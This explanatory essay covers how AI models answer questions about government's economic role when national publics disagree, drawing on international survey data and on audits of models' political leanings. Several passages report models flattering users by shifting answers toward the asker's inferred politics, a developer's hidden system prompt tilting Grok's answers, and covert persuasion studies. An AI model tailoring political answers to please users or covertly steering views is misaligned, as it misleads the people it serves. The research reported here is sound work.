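# How AI models should answer questions about the state and the market when countries disagree

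## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that products built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, now answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people. Some of those questions are about government's role in the economy, such as how heavily it should tax, how much it should redistribute, what it should run itself and what it should leave alone. People in different countries disagree about this, and the same few models serve most of them. A model's developer therefore determines, deliberately or not, how the model answers a Norwegian and a Texan who ask the same question.

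One example is the question "Should the government reduce the gap between rich and poor?" The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running international poll, has asked about the role of government in five rounds since 1985, and the 2016 round covered 35 countries, according to GESIS's *ISSP data on the role of government out now*. In *An Overview of Attitudes and Opinions On the Role of Government*, Hadler, Eder and Mayer tracked attitudes in seven countries, including Norway, the United States and Hungary, starting from the idea that people's views match the kind of welfare state they live in.

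Suppose three people, one each in Oslo, Houston and Budapest, ask the same model the question and add nothing else. The model could refuse to answer. It could lay out the main views and the reasons for each, without choosing one. It could give each person the view most common in their own country. It could give all three the answer it judges best. Or it could first ask each of them what they think.

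Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, add avoidance to the list, meaning a reply that stays on topic without answering the question. In their example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and is told that schools serve children between 5 and 18. They also describe the trade-offs of each choice. A refusal is easy to understand and takes no side, but it frustrates people and can withhold information they need, such as what their rights are. A full range of views informs people better, but it takes longer to read, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

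Whether a model takes a position is separate from which position it takes. Timoneda scored the two separately in 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems on five topics, none of them economic. On abortion, Google's Gemma took no position with any user, while OpenAI's GPT engaged with every user and mirrored their politics. Timoneda counts a both-sides overview as a refusal because it takes no position, but Fisher and colleagues treat it as different from refusing, which matters when comparing studies.

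### Facts and values in one question

A *state-versus-market question* is about what government should own, provide, regulate, tax or redistribute, and what it should leave to markets and individuals. Examples include rent control and public health insurance. These questions make up the *economic axis*, a left-right scale that covers taxes, welfare, ownership and regulation but not abortion or other social or cultural issues. A person or a model can be left-wing on social or cultural issues and right-wing on economic ones.

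Most of these questions have a factual part and a value part. How a higher top tax rate affects incomes, hours worked and revenue is a factual question, even when economists can't yet answer it well. How much equality is worth compared with the liberty to keep what one earns or the security of a guaranteed income is a value question. Two people who agree on every estimate can still disagree about the tax rate because one of them minds inequality more. People who want the same society can also disagree, for example if one expects the rich to move their money abroad.

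*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between correct and reasonable answers. An answer is correct if somebody can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. This distinction does not quite match the one between fact and value, because several answers may be reasonable on a factual question, such as how redistribution affects growth in the long run, and a value that almost everyone shares would count as correct.

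More capable models should get better at the factual part. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's essay on the rules it writes for its models, says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a field like mathematics but can't settle which tradeoffs between values to make. Even a model that forecast tax revenue perfectly would not learn from the forecast how much a narrower gap is worth to the person in Houston.

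### What a default is, and how a model acquires one

A model's *default stance* is the position, or balance of positions, it gives when neither the user nor the developer has asked for a particular one. OpenAI calls defaults "overridable starting points". Researchers often try to measure a default with a *forced-choice test*, in which the model must respond to a political statement by picking from a fixed set of answers, such as "agree" or "disagree". The results are easy to count, but the person in Oslo gets a few paragraphs, and earlier work that Timoneda reviews found that models answer differently in open-ended conversation.

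The default starts to form in pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. No one deliberately trains it toward a view on taxes at this stage, but the text contains many arguments about taxes, and some positions appear more often than others. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the text behind three open models and used other models to label it. Only about 5 percent of the pre-training documents had a political leaning, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The researchers then compared the documents with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including the welfare state and economic policy, and found an average correlation of 0.88, though I would not rely heavily on that figure.

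Each correlation is based on only eight data points, and for one of the three models it was not statistically significant. The documents were all in English. The correlations also do not show that changing the text would change the model.

A model fresh from pre-training tends to continue a text instead of answering it. In Timoneda's example, it may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with a similar question about Germany. Developers first train it on questions paired with good answers. Then people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the first model until it scores well. Sometimes another AI does the ranking. The raters' tastes shape the model's default, so it matters who they are. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a lottery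 to pick 145 raters from a larger pool so that they matched the US adult population on traits such as age, religion and education. Models trained only on ratings from those 145 people matched a set of principles from a representative American panel more closely than models trained on ratings from the whole pool.

Ratings do not wipe out what came before them. In the standard mathematics of this training, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the finished model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

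$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{base}(y|x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

where $\pi_{base}$ is the probability before the ratings, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the earlier model was twice as likely to answer "yes" as "no" on redistribution, and the reward model scores the two alike, the finished model is still twice as likely to answer "yes". The reward model has a history too, because developers usually build it out of a language model. Asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. An earlier study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), found that every ordinary open reward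 model it covered scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones.

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in what it calls a constitution. To write such rules, as Timoneda points out, a company must decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and whose views deserve a hearing. A rule that treats tax policy as a matter of opinion already does much to determine the answer in all three cities. Models do not fully follow these rules, however. OpenAI aims to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of the present, and acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully comply.

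The last layer is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It is quick and easy to change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints in July 2025 after Musk's company xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how Times reporters then asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the prompt. By July 11 the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. A prompt can also set a stance on a single policy. *Eight weeks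 of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) used hidden instructions to argue for or against a universal basic income, and the two versions differed only in the words that gave the stance.

An outsider usually can't tell which of these layers produced a given answer, and it's harder when the answer also depends on what the user has said. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it inferred from a user's earlier statements, and that it focused mostly on American views even when nobody had mentioned a country. The person in Budapest may therefore get an answer suited to Houston if they don't say where they are.

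### The choices inside a balanced answer

Two kinds of fairness are easy to confuse, and both still require the writer to make choices. *Even-handedness* means treating opposing political requests with equal depth, effort and quality. For example, a model that writes equally good speeches for and against a wealth tax is even-handed, even though each speech is one-sided. *Balanced coverage* means answering with the range of reasonable views instead of choosing one.

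Two answers can make the same claims but leave different impressions because of the order, as with "Redistribution narrows the gap, but it can weaken the incentive to work" and "Redistribution can weaken the incentive to work, but it narrows the gap." *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and also describes subtler habits, such as attaching caveats to only one side or demanding more proof from it. The researchers gave models matching requests about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had another model judge how symmetrical the rhetoric was. No leading model scored above 50 percent. The requests were for praise or criticism rather than an overview, so the scores do not measure how a model handles the plain question about rich and poor.

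Wording can matter even more. NORC, the research organisation behind the US General Social Survey, found that support for spending was 43.7 points lower when the question said "welfare" than when it said "assistance to the poor". The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* reports that two-thirds of respondents to the 2010 survey thought too little was spent on "assistance to the poor". The effect is not universal, since YouGov found no significant difference when it swapped "government welfare" for "government assistance" in questions about the people who receive it. But a model has to use some word, and it can't know in advance which ones will sway the reader.

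Fisher and colleagues argue that no neutral point exists, since a moderate view is itself a political position and silence tends to favour the stronger side. Even simply stating what the government now spends may look like approval of the amount. Calling a view moderate or mainstream requires a *reference public*, the population whose opinions decide what counts as the middle, and that middle may differ between Norway and the United States.

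### Three ways to reflect many views

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, meaning that it can reflect many views instead of one. One of these, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question $x$, the window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers, and the model should give all of them, either as a list or combined in one response. This is a stricter form of balanced coverage. A window that is too wide presents poorly supported claims as equal to the others, while one that is too narrow leaves out opinions people actually hold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Developers can also train models directly for Overton pluralism, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports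 doing so with a single small model.

Under distributional pluralism, the model is instead as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. This is a form of *opinion matching*, which means making a model's answers follow the distribution of opinion in a given population. If 60 percent of Hungarians said yes to reducing the gap (an invented figure), the model would say yes in six conversations out of ten, and two neighbours in Budapest could get opposite answers. That is odd as advice but useful for simulating a survey, one of the main uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. They also found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant tends to make this match worse. On a scale where zero means identical answers, one Gemma model's distance from US survey responses grew from 0.36 to 0.52 after that training. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but nearly all of those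 compared showed the same pattern.

Under steerable pluralism, a model adopts a particular perspective when a user or developer asks it to. *Steerability* is the capacity to do this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the perspective may be that of a whole culture, a school of thought such as classical liberalism, or one person's values. Somebody still has to decide which perspectives are off limits, and a model told to answer "as a Hungarian" may produce a stereotype.

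Steering toward a country is one form of *localisation*, which means adapting answers to a country's language, law, facts or values. A model can adapt an answer to some of these but not others. For example, an answer in Hungarian that cites Hungarian tax rates may still weigh equality against liberty exactly as the Houston answer does.

The main positions on what the default should be draw on these ideas, alone or combined. One is that a model should give the same balanced answer in Oslo, Houston and Budapest. Another is that the answer should fit each country's circumstances and what its people think. Others are that evidence, or a set of basic rights, should guide the answer even where local opinion is against it. Some people would let the user choose the stance, so that the model adopts or drops a viewpoint on request.

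## How far national publics differ on the role of government

People in Oslo, Houston and Budapest agree about some of the tasks government should take on but differ a lot about others. Where they differ, a model that gives all three the same answer is likely to draw more objections than where they agree.

The best single source on these national differences is still the 2016 round of the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which 48,720 people said whether each task on a list definitely should be, probably should be, probably should not be or definitely should not be the government's responsibility. The table gives Hadler and colleagues' figures for the percentage who chose "definitely should be" in the seven countries that have taken part in every round since 1985 or 1990.

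| Country | Reduce income differences | Provide a job for everyone | Provide health care for the sick | Decent living standard for the unemployed | Help industry grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.7 | 11.4 | 49.4 | 16.1 | 28.2 |
| Australia | 31.1 | 12.3 | 67.4 | 12.8 | 21.3 |
| United Kingdom | 33.3 | 14.9 | 68.1 | 15.0 | 32.0 |
| West Germany | 28.9 | 20.5 | 53.4 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
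| Norway | 44.9 | 34.5 | 87.4 | 31.6 | 19.9 |
| Hungary | 47.8 | 49.6 | 73.0 | 25.1 | 40.6 |
| Israel | 44.5 | 29.2 | 65.4 | 21.5 | 44.2 |
| All 35 countries | 45.7 | 39.0 | 67.3 | 30.7 | 37.0 |

The German figures cover only the former West Germany, and the Israeli figures cover only the Jewish population, because the early survey rounds left out everyone else. National samples usually have between 1,000 and 1,500 people, so chance could easily produce a gap of two points, like the one between Americans and West Germans on income differences, but not a gap of twenty.

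The widest gaps between countries, at 38 percentage points each, are on jobs and health care. About one American in nine thinks that government should definitely provide a job for everyone who wants one, compared with half of Hungarians. Health care has broader support, with about half of the public saying that government should definitely provide it even in the United States. Health care and a decent living standard for old people are the two most popular government tasks in all seven countries.

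The ranking of countries also changes from task to task. Americans are more likely than Norwegians to say that government should definitely help industry grow. They are also more likely than Hungarians or West Germans to say that it should definitely keep prices under control (32.2 percent, against 27.2 and 18.2). "Pro-state" and "pro-market" are therefore rough labels for whole countries. A model that relied only on Norway being more pro-state than the United States would wrongly predict that Norwegians are more likely to want government to help industry.

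The seven countries are also not very representative of the world. Across all 35 countries, 46.5 percent say government should definitely control prices, more than in any of the seven. Of the seven, only Hungary is above the overall figure on jobs. Norway, often cited in American arguments as an example of big government, is almost exactly average on reducing income differences, whereas the United States, West Germany and Australia are unusual.

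The 73 percent of Americans who did not choose "definitely" include everyone who answered "probably should be". *How does inequality shape the demand for redistribution?*, a chapter by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a looser measure. It counts everyone who agreed or strongly agreed, in surveys from 2017, that reducing income differences is the government's responsibility. The average across OECD countries was 70 percent. The United States again came last, Australia, Britain and New Zealand were also low, and Latvia and Portugal were among the highest. The wording and the countries differ from those of the 2016 survey, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the support for redistribution evidently comes from people who hold the view mildly.

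These answers are now ten years old. The questionnaire for the sixth round, ISSP's *2026 Role of Government VI* (2025), was ready in July 2025. ACSPRI's *The Australian Survey of Social Attitudes* gives May 2026 to May 2027 as the dates for the Australian interviews in this round, and ISSP's *Modules by year* lists the first partial data release for spring 2028.

Hadler and colleagues found that attitudes to government's responsibilities changed less within countries over three decades than they differed between countries, and found no general shift toward deregulation even as many governments deregulated. However, British support for government responsibility fell in every area, while Americans and Australians came to favour more help for the sick and the old. It is hard to know how much has changed since 2016. The pandemic may have shifted views, since the OECD found that people who had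 suffered hardship during it wanted more redistribution than others did.

### Ownership, self-reliance and reform

The World Values Survey, another long-running international poll, asks who should own businesses, which the ISSP's list of responsibilities does not cover. Respondents choose a number from 1 (private ownership should increase) to 10 (government ownership should increase). In the most recent completed wave, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2021 (World Values Survey, 2024), American respondents averaged 3.7, Russian respondents 6.4, and Chinese respondents, interviewed in 2018, 5.7 (World Values Survey, *Private vs state ownership of business (Q107)*, 2024).

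The scale runs the other way in the World Values Survey's *Government's vs individual's responsibility (Q108)* (2024), where 1 means that government should take more responsibility for seeing that everyone is provided for and 10 means that people should take more responsibility for themselves. A high score therefore favors the state on the ownership question but the individual on this one, so averaging the two without reversing one scale gives a meaningless result. The average score was 5.6 in the United States, 5.5 in Taiwan and 7.9 in Iraq.

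| Question | Country and year | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (10 = more government ownership) | United States, 2017 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| | Russia, 2017 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| | China, 2018 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Responsibility (10 = more individual responsibility) | United States, 2017 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| | Taiwan, 2019 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| | Iraq, 2018 | 7.9 | 2.5 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. All the figures come from raw counts of respondents, without weights to make the sample resemble the population, and exclude people who gave no answer. In Russia, about a tenth of the sample gave no answer on ownership, and nearly all of them said they didn't know. Still, the Russian result seems reliable, because the average in 2011 was 6.6, according to the World Values Survey's *Private vs state ownership of business (V97)* (2021).

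The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so Americans lean heavily toward private ownership but are almost exactly in the middle on whether government should provide for people. The Iraqi figure is unusual because nearly 38 percent of Iraqis chose 10, the most individualist answer. They may have meant it, perhaps because they expect little from their government, but a reversed scale in the interviews or the data file would also produce a result like this. The figure shouldn't carry much weight until somebody has ruled that out.

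A newer survey covers more countries but gives less information about the direction of change people want. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 36 countries how much their economic system needed to change. Wike, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *Support for changing the current economic system*, report that in the median country 52 percent wanted major changes, 20 percent wanted complete reform and only 3 percent wanted no change. Majorities in Nigeria and Tunisia wanted complete reform. The Netherlands, Singapore and Sweden were the only countries where fewer than half wanted at least major changes.

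None of this shows whether people want more state or more market. A Tunisian who would sell off every state company and one who would nationalise the banks can both choose "complete reform". In nearly all the countries, people who saw inequality as a very big problem were keener on change, and many of them presumably want more redistribution. But in 31 of the 36, people who thought the economy was doing badly were also keener on change, and they could want either more state or more market. The answers can also change quickly, unlike those in the ISSP. The share of Australians who wanted major changes or complete reform doubled from 32 percent in 2021 to 64 percent in 2024, and Australians seem unlikely to have changed their basic view of government that much in three years.

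### Why countries differ, and which ones do not fit

Hadler and colleagues base their welfare-state explanation on that of the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, who in 1990 divided rich capitalist countries into three welfare regimes. In a *liberal* regime such as the United States, the state mostly helps the poor, and everyone else relies largely on the market. In a *conservative* regime such as Germany, people earn social insurance through their jobs, and higher earners get larger benefits. In a *social democratic* regime such as Norway, the state gives everyone generous benefits funded by high taxes. Other researchers later added a "radical" variant of the liberal type for Australia, and separate groups for formerly socialist countries.

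On this account, voters keep a system going because it matches their ideas of what is fair, and living under it shapes what they expect. A Norwegian who has used public hospitals since birth is likely to think it normal for the state to run them. This mutual influence would also explain why attitudes change so slowly.

The scheme fits the countries at its two ends, Norway and the United States, fairly well. Norwegians are far more likely than Americans to say that government should be responsible for jobs, health care, the old and the unemployed. They are also less keen on cutting regulation, with 8.3 percent strongly in favour compared with 17.7 percent of Americans. Hadler and colleagues also say that Norwegians are the least in favour of cutting government spending, but in their own figures the British are lower, at 8.8 percent compared with Norway's 16.7 percent.

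The pattern is much less clear in the middle. On some tasks, West Germans fall outside the range between Americans and Norwegians, although as citizens of a conservative welfare regime they would be expected to fall within it. Only 13.2 percent say government should definitely provide a decent living standard for the unemployed, a smaller share than in the United States. Hadler and colleagues suggest that market-friendly reforms in recent decades may have changed German attitudes, which is plausible, but they do not test it. Britons are close to Americans on the unemployed and close to the 35-country average on health care.

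Hungary and Israel are even harder to place on a single line from liberal to social democratic. Some researchers class Hungary as a conservative welfare state led by the government, yet Hungarians are much more supportive than Norwegians of guaranteed jobs and help for industry. But 40.7 percent of Hungarians also strongly favour cutting government spending, and 22 percent strongly favour reducing business regulation, both the highest shares in the seven countries. Israelis also strongly support both intervention and cuts.

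The OECD's results also fit the regime scheme poorly for social democratic countries. Within Europe, Nordic publics tend to be less likely than others to say that reducing income differences is the government's job. *Support for Governmental Income Redistribution in Nordic Countries* treats the regimes as ideal types, simplified models that real countries match only in part. It notes that countries in the same regime can differ and that researchers sometimes disagree about where a country belongs. That is a sensible way to use the scheme, but it means that knowing a country's regime is a poor substitute for surveying its people.

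Beliefs about how the economy works may explain as much of the difference between countries as institutions do. Using 2009 survey data from 28 countries, the OECD related support for redistribution to four national averages: how wide people thought the gap between top and bottom pay was, how wide they thought it should be, how far they believed that parents' position determines their children's, and how many thought hard work matters for getting ahead. The four averages accounted for 58 percent of the variation between countries in the share of people who strongly agreed that government should reduce income differences. With the other three held constant, strong support for redistribution was about five percentage points lower where the share who thought hard work matters was ten points higher.

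With only 28 countries and four explanatory factors, those estimates are imprecise. They also do not show that the beliefs come first, since a welfare state could itself shape what people believe about effort and luck. Some experimental evidence does support the link. The OECD describes a study in which people in 60 countries could change the pay gap between two real workers, and they were more reluctant to narrow it when it depended on the workers' performance. If such beliefs matter, part of the apparent clash of values between Houston and Budapest is a disagreement about facts, such as how wide the gap is and how people end up on either side of it.

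### "More" compared with what?

Some ISSP answers, taken at face value, suggest that Americans want a bigger state than Norwegians do. Respondents said whether government should spend much less (1), the same as now (3) or much more (5) in each area. On education, the American average was 4.05 and the Norwegian 3.63. Americans also averaged higher on old age pensions (3.72 against 3.50) and unemployment benefits (3.12 against 2.92), but Norwegians averaged higher on health (3.92 against 3.74).

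This is because "more" means more than now, and the Norwegian state already spends a great deal. When asked whether the government should be responsible at all for a decent standard of living for the old, 80 percent of Norwegians said "definitely", compared with only 47.7 percent of Americans. Hadler and colleagues similarly argue that Scandinavians in general may not want further redistribution but may still support the high level they have. A model that learned about Norway only from the spending questions could tell the person in Oslo that Norwegians are rather sceptical of public spending.

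The same problem affects questions that look absolute. Whether government should "reduce" income differences depends on how large they are now, so someone who thinks their country is already equal enough can reasonably say no. This may be why the Nordic countries score below much of Europe on that question, and why Norway is only average in the ISSP's results. A Norwegian and a Hungarian who want the same distribution of income could give opposite answers if only one of their countries already has it.

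Relative wording can also hide how far apart people are. The World Values Survey's ownership scale runs from private ownership "should be increased" to government ownership "should be increased". The Russian state already owns a much larger share of industry than the American government does, yet Russians still lean toward more government ownership while Americans lean toward less. If people answer with their own country in mind, the economies they would like are further apart than the 2.7-point gap between their averages suggests. The wording therefore makes Norway look less statist than it is and understates the gap between Russia and the United States, and no single correction would fix both problems.

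### Agreeing with a principle and paying for it

A question about whether government should reduce income differences omits how. The government could raise taxes on the rich, pay larger benefits, set a higher minimum wage or spend more on schools in poor districts. The question also omits the cost, and a person can sincerely agree with the aim but oppose every tax that would pay for it.

In its 2020 survey, *Risks that Matter*, the OECD asked people separately whether government should do more or less to reduce income differences and whether it should tax the rich more than it does now to support the poor. The same people did not always support both. Women were more likely than men to want government to do more, but no more likely to want higher taxes on the rich. People with high incomes were less supportive than others of either, and the difference was larger for the tax.

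An American experiment described by the OECD shows that general support for government action does not always extend to specific policies. The researcher gave randomly chosen people different estimates of the pay gap between men and women. Those who saw the larger estimate were more concerned about the gap and more likely to say that government should do much more about it. Their support for individual policies hardly changed, except that it rose moderately for stricter equal pay laws and stronger affirmative action. The OECD suggests that people may doubt that the policies would work, or may each favour a different one.

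That second possibility can arise even when everyone's views are consistent. In an invented example, 75 percent of a country wants a narrower gap between rich and poor, but a third of them would accept only a wealth tax, a third only a higher minimum wage and a third only better schools. Three-quarters of the public would then oppose each policy, even though the same share wants the gap narrowed. A model that answered a question about a wealth tax by reporting that 75 percent want a narrower gap would badly mislead the person who asked.

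Hungarians and Israelis want both spending cuts and more government intervention. These views can be consistent, since someone could want to cut waste or military spending and use the savings to create jobs. But the combination makes "Hungarians want a bigger state" a risky summary, even though Hungarians rank highest in several columns of the ISSP's results.

### Disagreement inside countries

National averages also make each country look more united than it is. One way to see how much so is to split the *variance*, which is the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall mean. If $K$ countries count equally, and country $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, the total splits exactly into a part within countries and a part between them:

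$$\sigma^2_{total} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\bar{\mu})^2$$

Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the country means. On the ownership question, the variances within countries are 5.14 in the United States, 6.22 in Russia and 6.54 in China, and their average is 5.97. The three means lie 1.60, 1.16 and 0.44 points from their average of 5.28, and the average squared distance is 1.36. The total variance is 7.33, with about 19 percent between countries and 81 percent within them.

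On the responsibility question, the United States and Taiwan differ by less than a tenth of a point, so practically all the variance is within the two countries. Adding Iraq raises the share of variance between countries to 15 percent, if the Iraqi figure is right. These three countries have very different economic histories, and a set of more similar countries would usually give a smaller share.

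The split also works for the ISSP's answers if "definitely" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0. The 21-point gap between Americans and Hungarians on reducing income differences accounts for only about 5 percent of the variance across the two countries combined. The 38-point gap between Americans and Norwegians on health care accounts for 17 percent. The share would reach 100 percent only if everyone in one country said "definitely" and no one in the other did.

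Countries still matter, even though they account for a small share of the variance. Some of the variance within a country is noise, because a person who picks 5 today might pick 7 next week, and this noise mostly cancels out in a national mean. A small share of the variance can also reflect an obvious difference. If you picked one American and one Russian at random from these samples, the Russian would favour more government ownership about 74 percent of the time, the American would about 16 percent of the time, and they would give the same answer the rest of the time. Nationality is a decent clue to what somebody thinks about state ownership, but guesses based on it would still be wrong for many people.

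Some of the disagreement within countries is related to income, age and beliefs about society. In the OECD's 2020 survey, people from richer households wanted less redistribution, while renters and the unemployed wanted more. Beliefs about society mattered about as much as income. With other characteristics held constant, 75 percent of people who saw a great deal of inequality and inherited disadvantage wanted government to do more to reduce income differences, compared with 51 percent of those who saw little of either. Wike and colleagues found that 77 percent of Americans under 35 wanted major economic changes or complete reform, as did 58 percent of those aged 50 and over.

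Two countries can have the same average even when opinion is more divided in one than in the other. The American and Taiwanese averages on responsibility are almost identical, but 30 percent of Americans chose one of the two extreme answers, 1 or 10, compared with only 16 percent of Taiwanese. An answer pitched at the American average of 5.6 would suit the quarter of Americans who chose 5 or 6, but more Americans chose 1 or 10, and they were split almost evenly between the two.

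## What stances models take on economic questions

When people disagree this much, any default economic stance will be left of some users and right of others. Researchers have tried to measure models' default stances with questionnaires, parliamentary votes and ordinary written answers. Most find that models lean left on economic questions, but how far they lean depends on the method and varies a lot between models.

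Many studies measure views on taxes and welfare together with views on abortion and immigration. For example, *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) ran models through the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties. The models, especially the larger ones, leaned toward left-wing parties. But left-wing parties in Germany also differ from right-wing ones on immigration and climate, so the match does not show where a model stands on economics. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and Lee, 2024) also found that most models lean left or centre-left, but that a model's size predicted little about its leaning.

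### How the Political Compass scores a model

The most common forced-choice test is the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. The respondent strongly agrees, agrees, disagrees or strongly disagrees with each, and there is no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two scores from −10 to 10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). Agreeing that the rich are too highly taxed moves the economic score to the right, and agreeing that land shouldn't be bought and sold moves it to the left.

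The website does not publish its scoring formula, so researchers often submit a model's answers there and record the result. Some of the statements are also poor measures of economic views. Many conservatives would agree that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but a model that agrees may get a more left-wing score.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model it is answering a political attitude survey for academic research, lists the permitted answers and forbids any explanation.

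### Why the same model can get different scores

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that most of them forced models to choose one of the test's answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed depending on how the prompt forced a choice, when the statements were paraphrased, and when the models could write freely.

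A small change of wording can reverse a model's answer. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B whether innocent people have no need to fear state security measures, and it answered "no". When they asked instead about people who had not committed any crime, it answered "yes".

The answer format also affects the results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that language models, like people, may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so it adds open-text answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presents every Political Compass statement twice, once with the "agree" options first and once with the "disagree" options first. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) averages results over 300 test configurations for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. With this design,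 a model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option, for example, ends up near the centre of the compass. A score near zero may therefore mean that a model has no consistent position rather than a moderate one.

Letting models decline has a similar effect. Phan and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of US policies and counted each refusal by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as an even split, so their results don't distinguish a refusal from an equal preference for both policies. Their scale also doesn't separate economic from social issues. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave a model 84 unfinished sentences to continue and got a balanced range of views every time. The paper argues that forced-choice tests find a left-wing lean partly because they don't allow a balanced answer.

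The choice of questions can matter as much as their format. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss election questionnaire with their answers on real Swiss referendums, and found them progressive on the questionnaire but centrist on the referendums. The comparison is less informative about economic views because the researchers left out eight questions about dividing up the budget, where left and right often differ most.

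Models' answers also depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three American and international questionnaires. All six models leaned left by default. The researchers then added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the Political Compass, scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5 moved from about −1.1 to 0.5, and four of the other five models also moved from left to right of center. These scores combine economic and social statements. When the asker instead claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the models' answers shifted much less.

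Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already assume a left-leaning asker. When asked to describe the person behind the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time. In another test, 75 percent of their responses were that the default asker wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models furthest to the left at the start shifted right the most. This is weak support for their explanation, since those models had more room to move. But the shift is large, and it means that a default score describes how a model answers someone who seems to be a researcher.

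### The economic scores of 26 models

Sakhawat and colleagues gave the Political Compass and two similar questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values, to 26 models, ten times each. All 26 scored left of centre on the Political Compass's economic axis, averaging −3.7. The table shows eleven of them.

| Model | Political Compass (−10 left, 10 right) | SapplyValues (−10 left, 10 right) | 8Values (100 left, 0 right) |
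|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −3.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −2.0 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3 | −4.2 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −1.7 | 64.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −3.0 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −4.1 | −2.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | −4.0 | −2.8 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | −2.8 | −2.9 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K2 | −2.7 | −2.0 | 68.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | −2.5 | −1.4 | 68.4 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 47.8 |

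xAI's Grok 4 was the only model to score right of centre on any of the three economic scales, and it did so on two of them. In a second round with seven models, the newer Grok 4.1 Fast scored 3.0 on the Political Compass, well to the right. On the social axis it scored −5.6, about as libertarian as GPT-5 at −6.1. A test that merged the two axes would have hidden most of the difference between them.

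The three questionnaires are much more consistent on the direction of the lean than on its size. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the furthest left of the 26 models on the Political Compass but only 18th on 8Values. Sakhawat and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between the economic scales, but the models' average scores on the Political Compass and 8Values have a correlation of only about 0.7.

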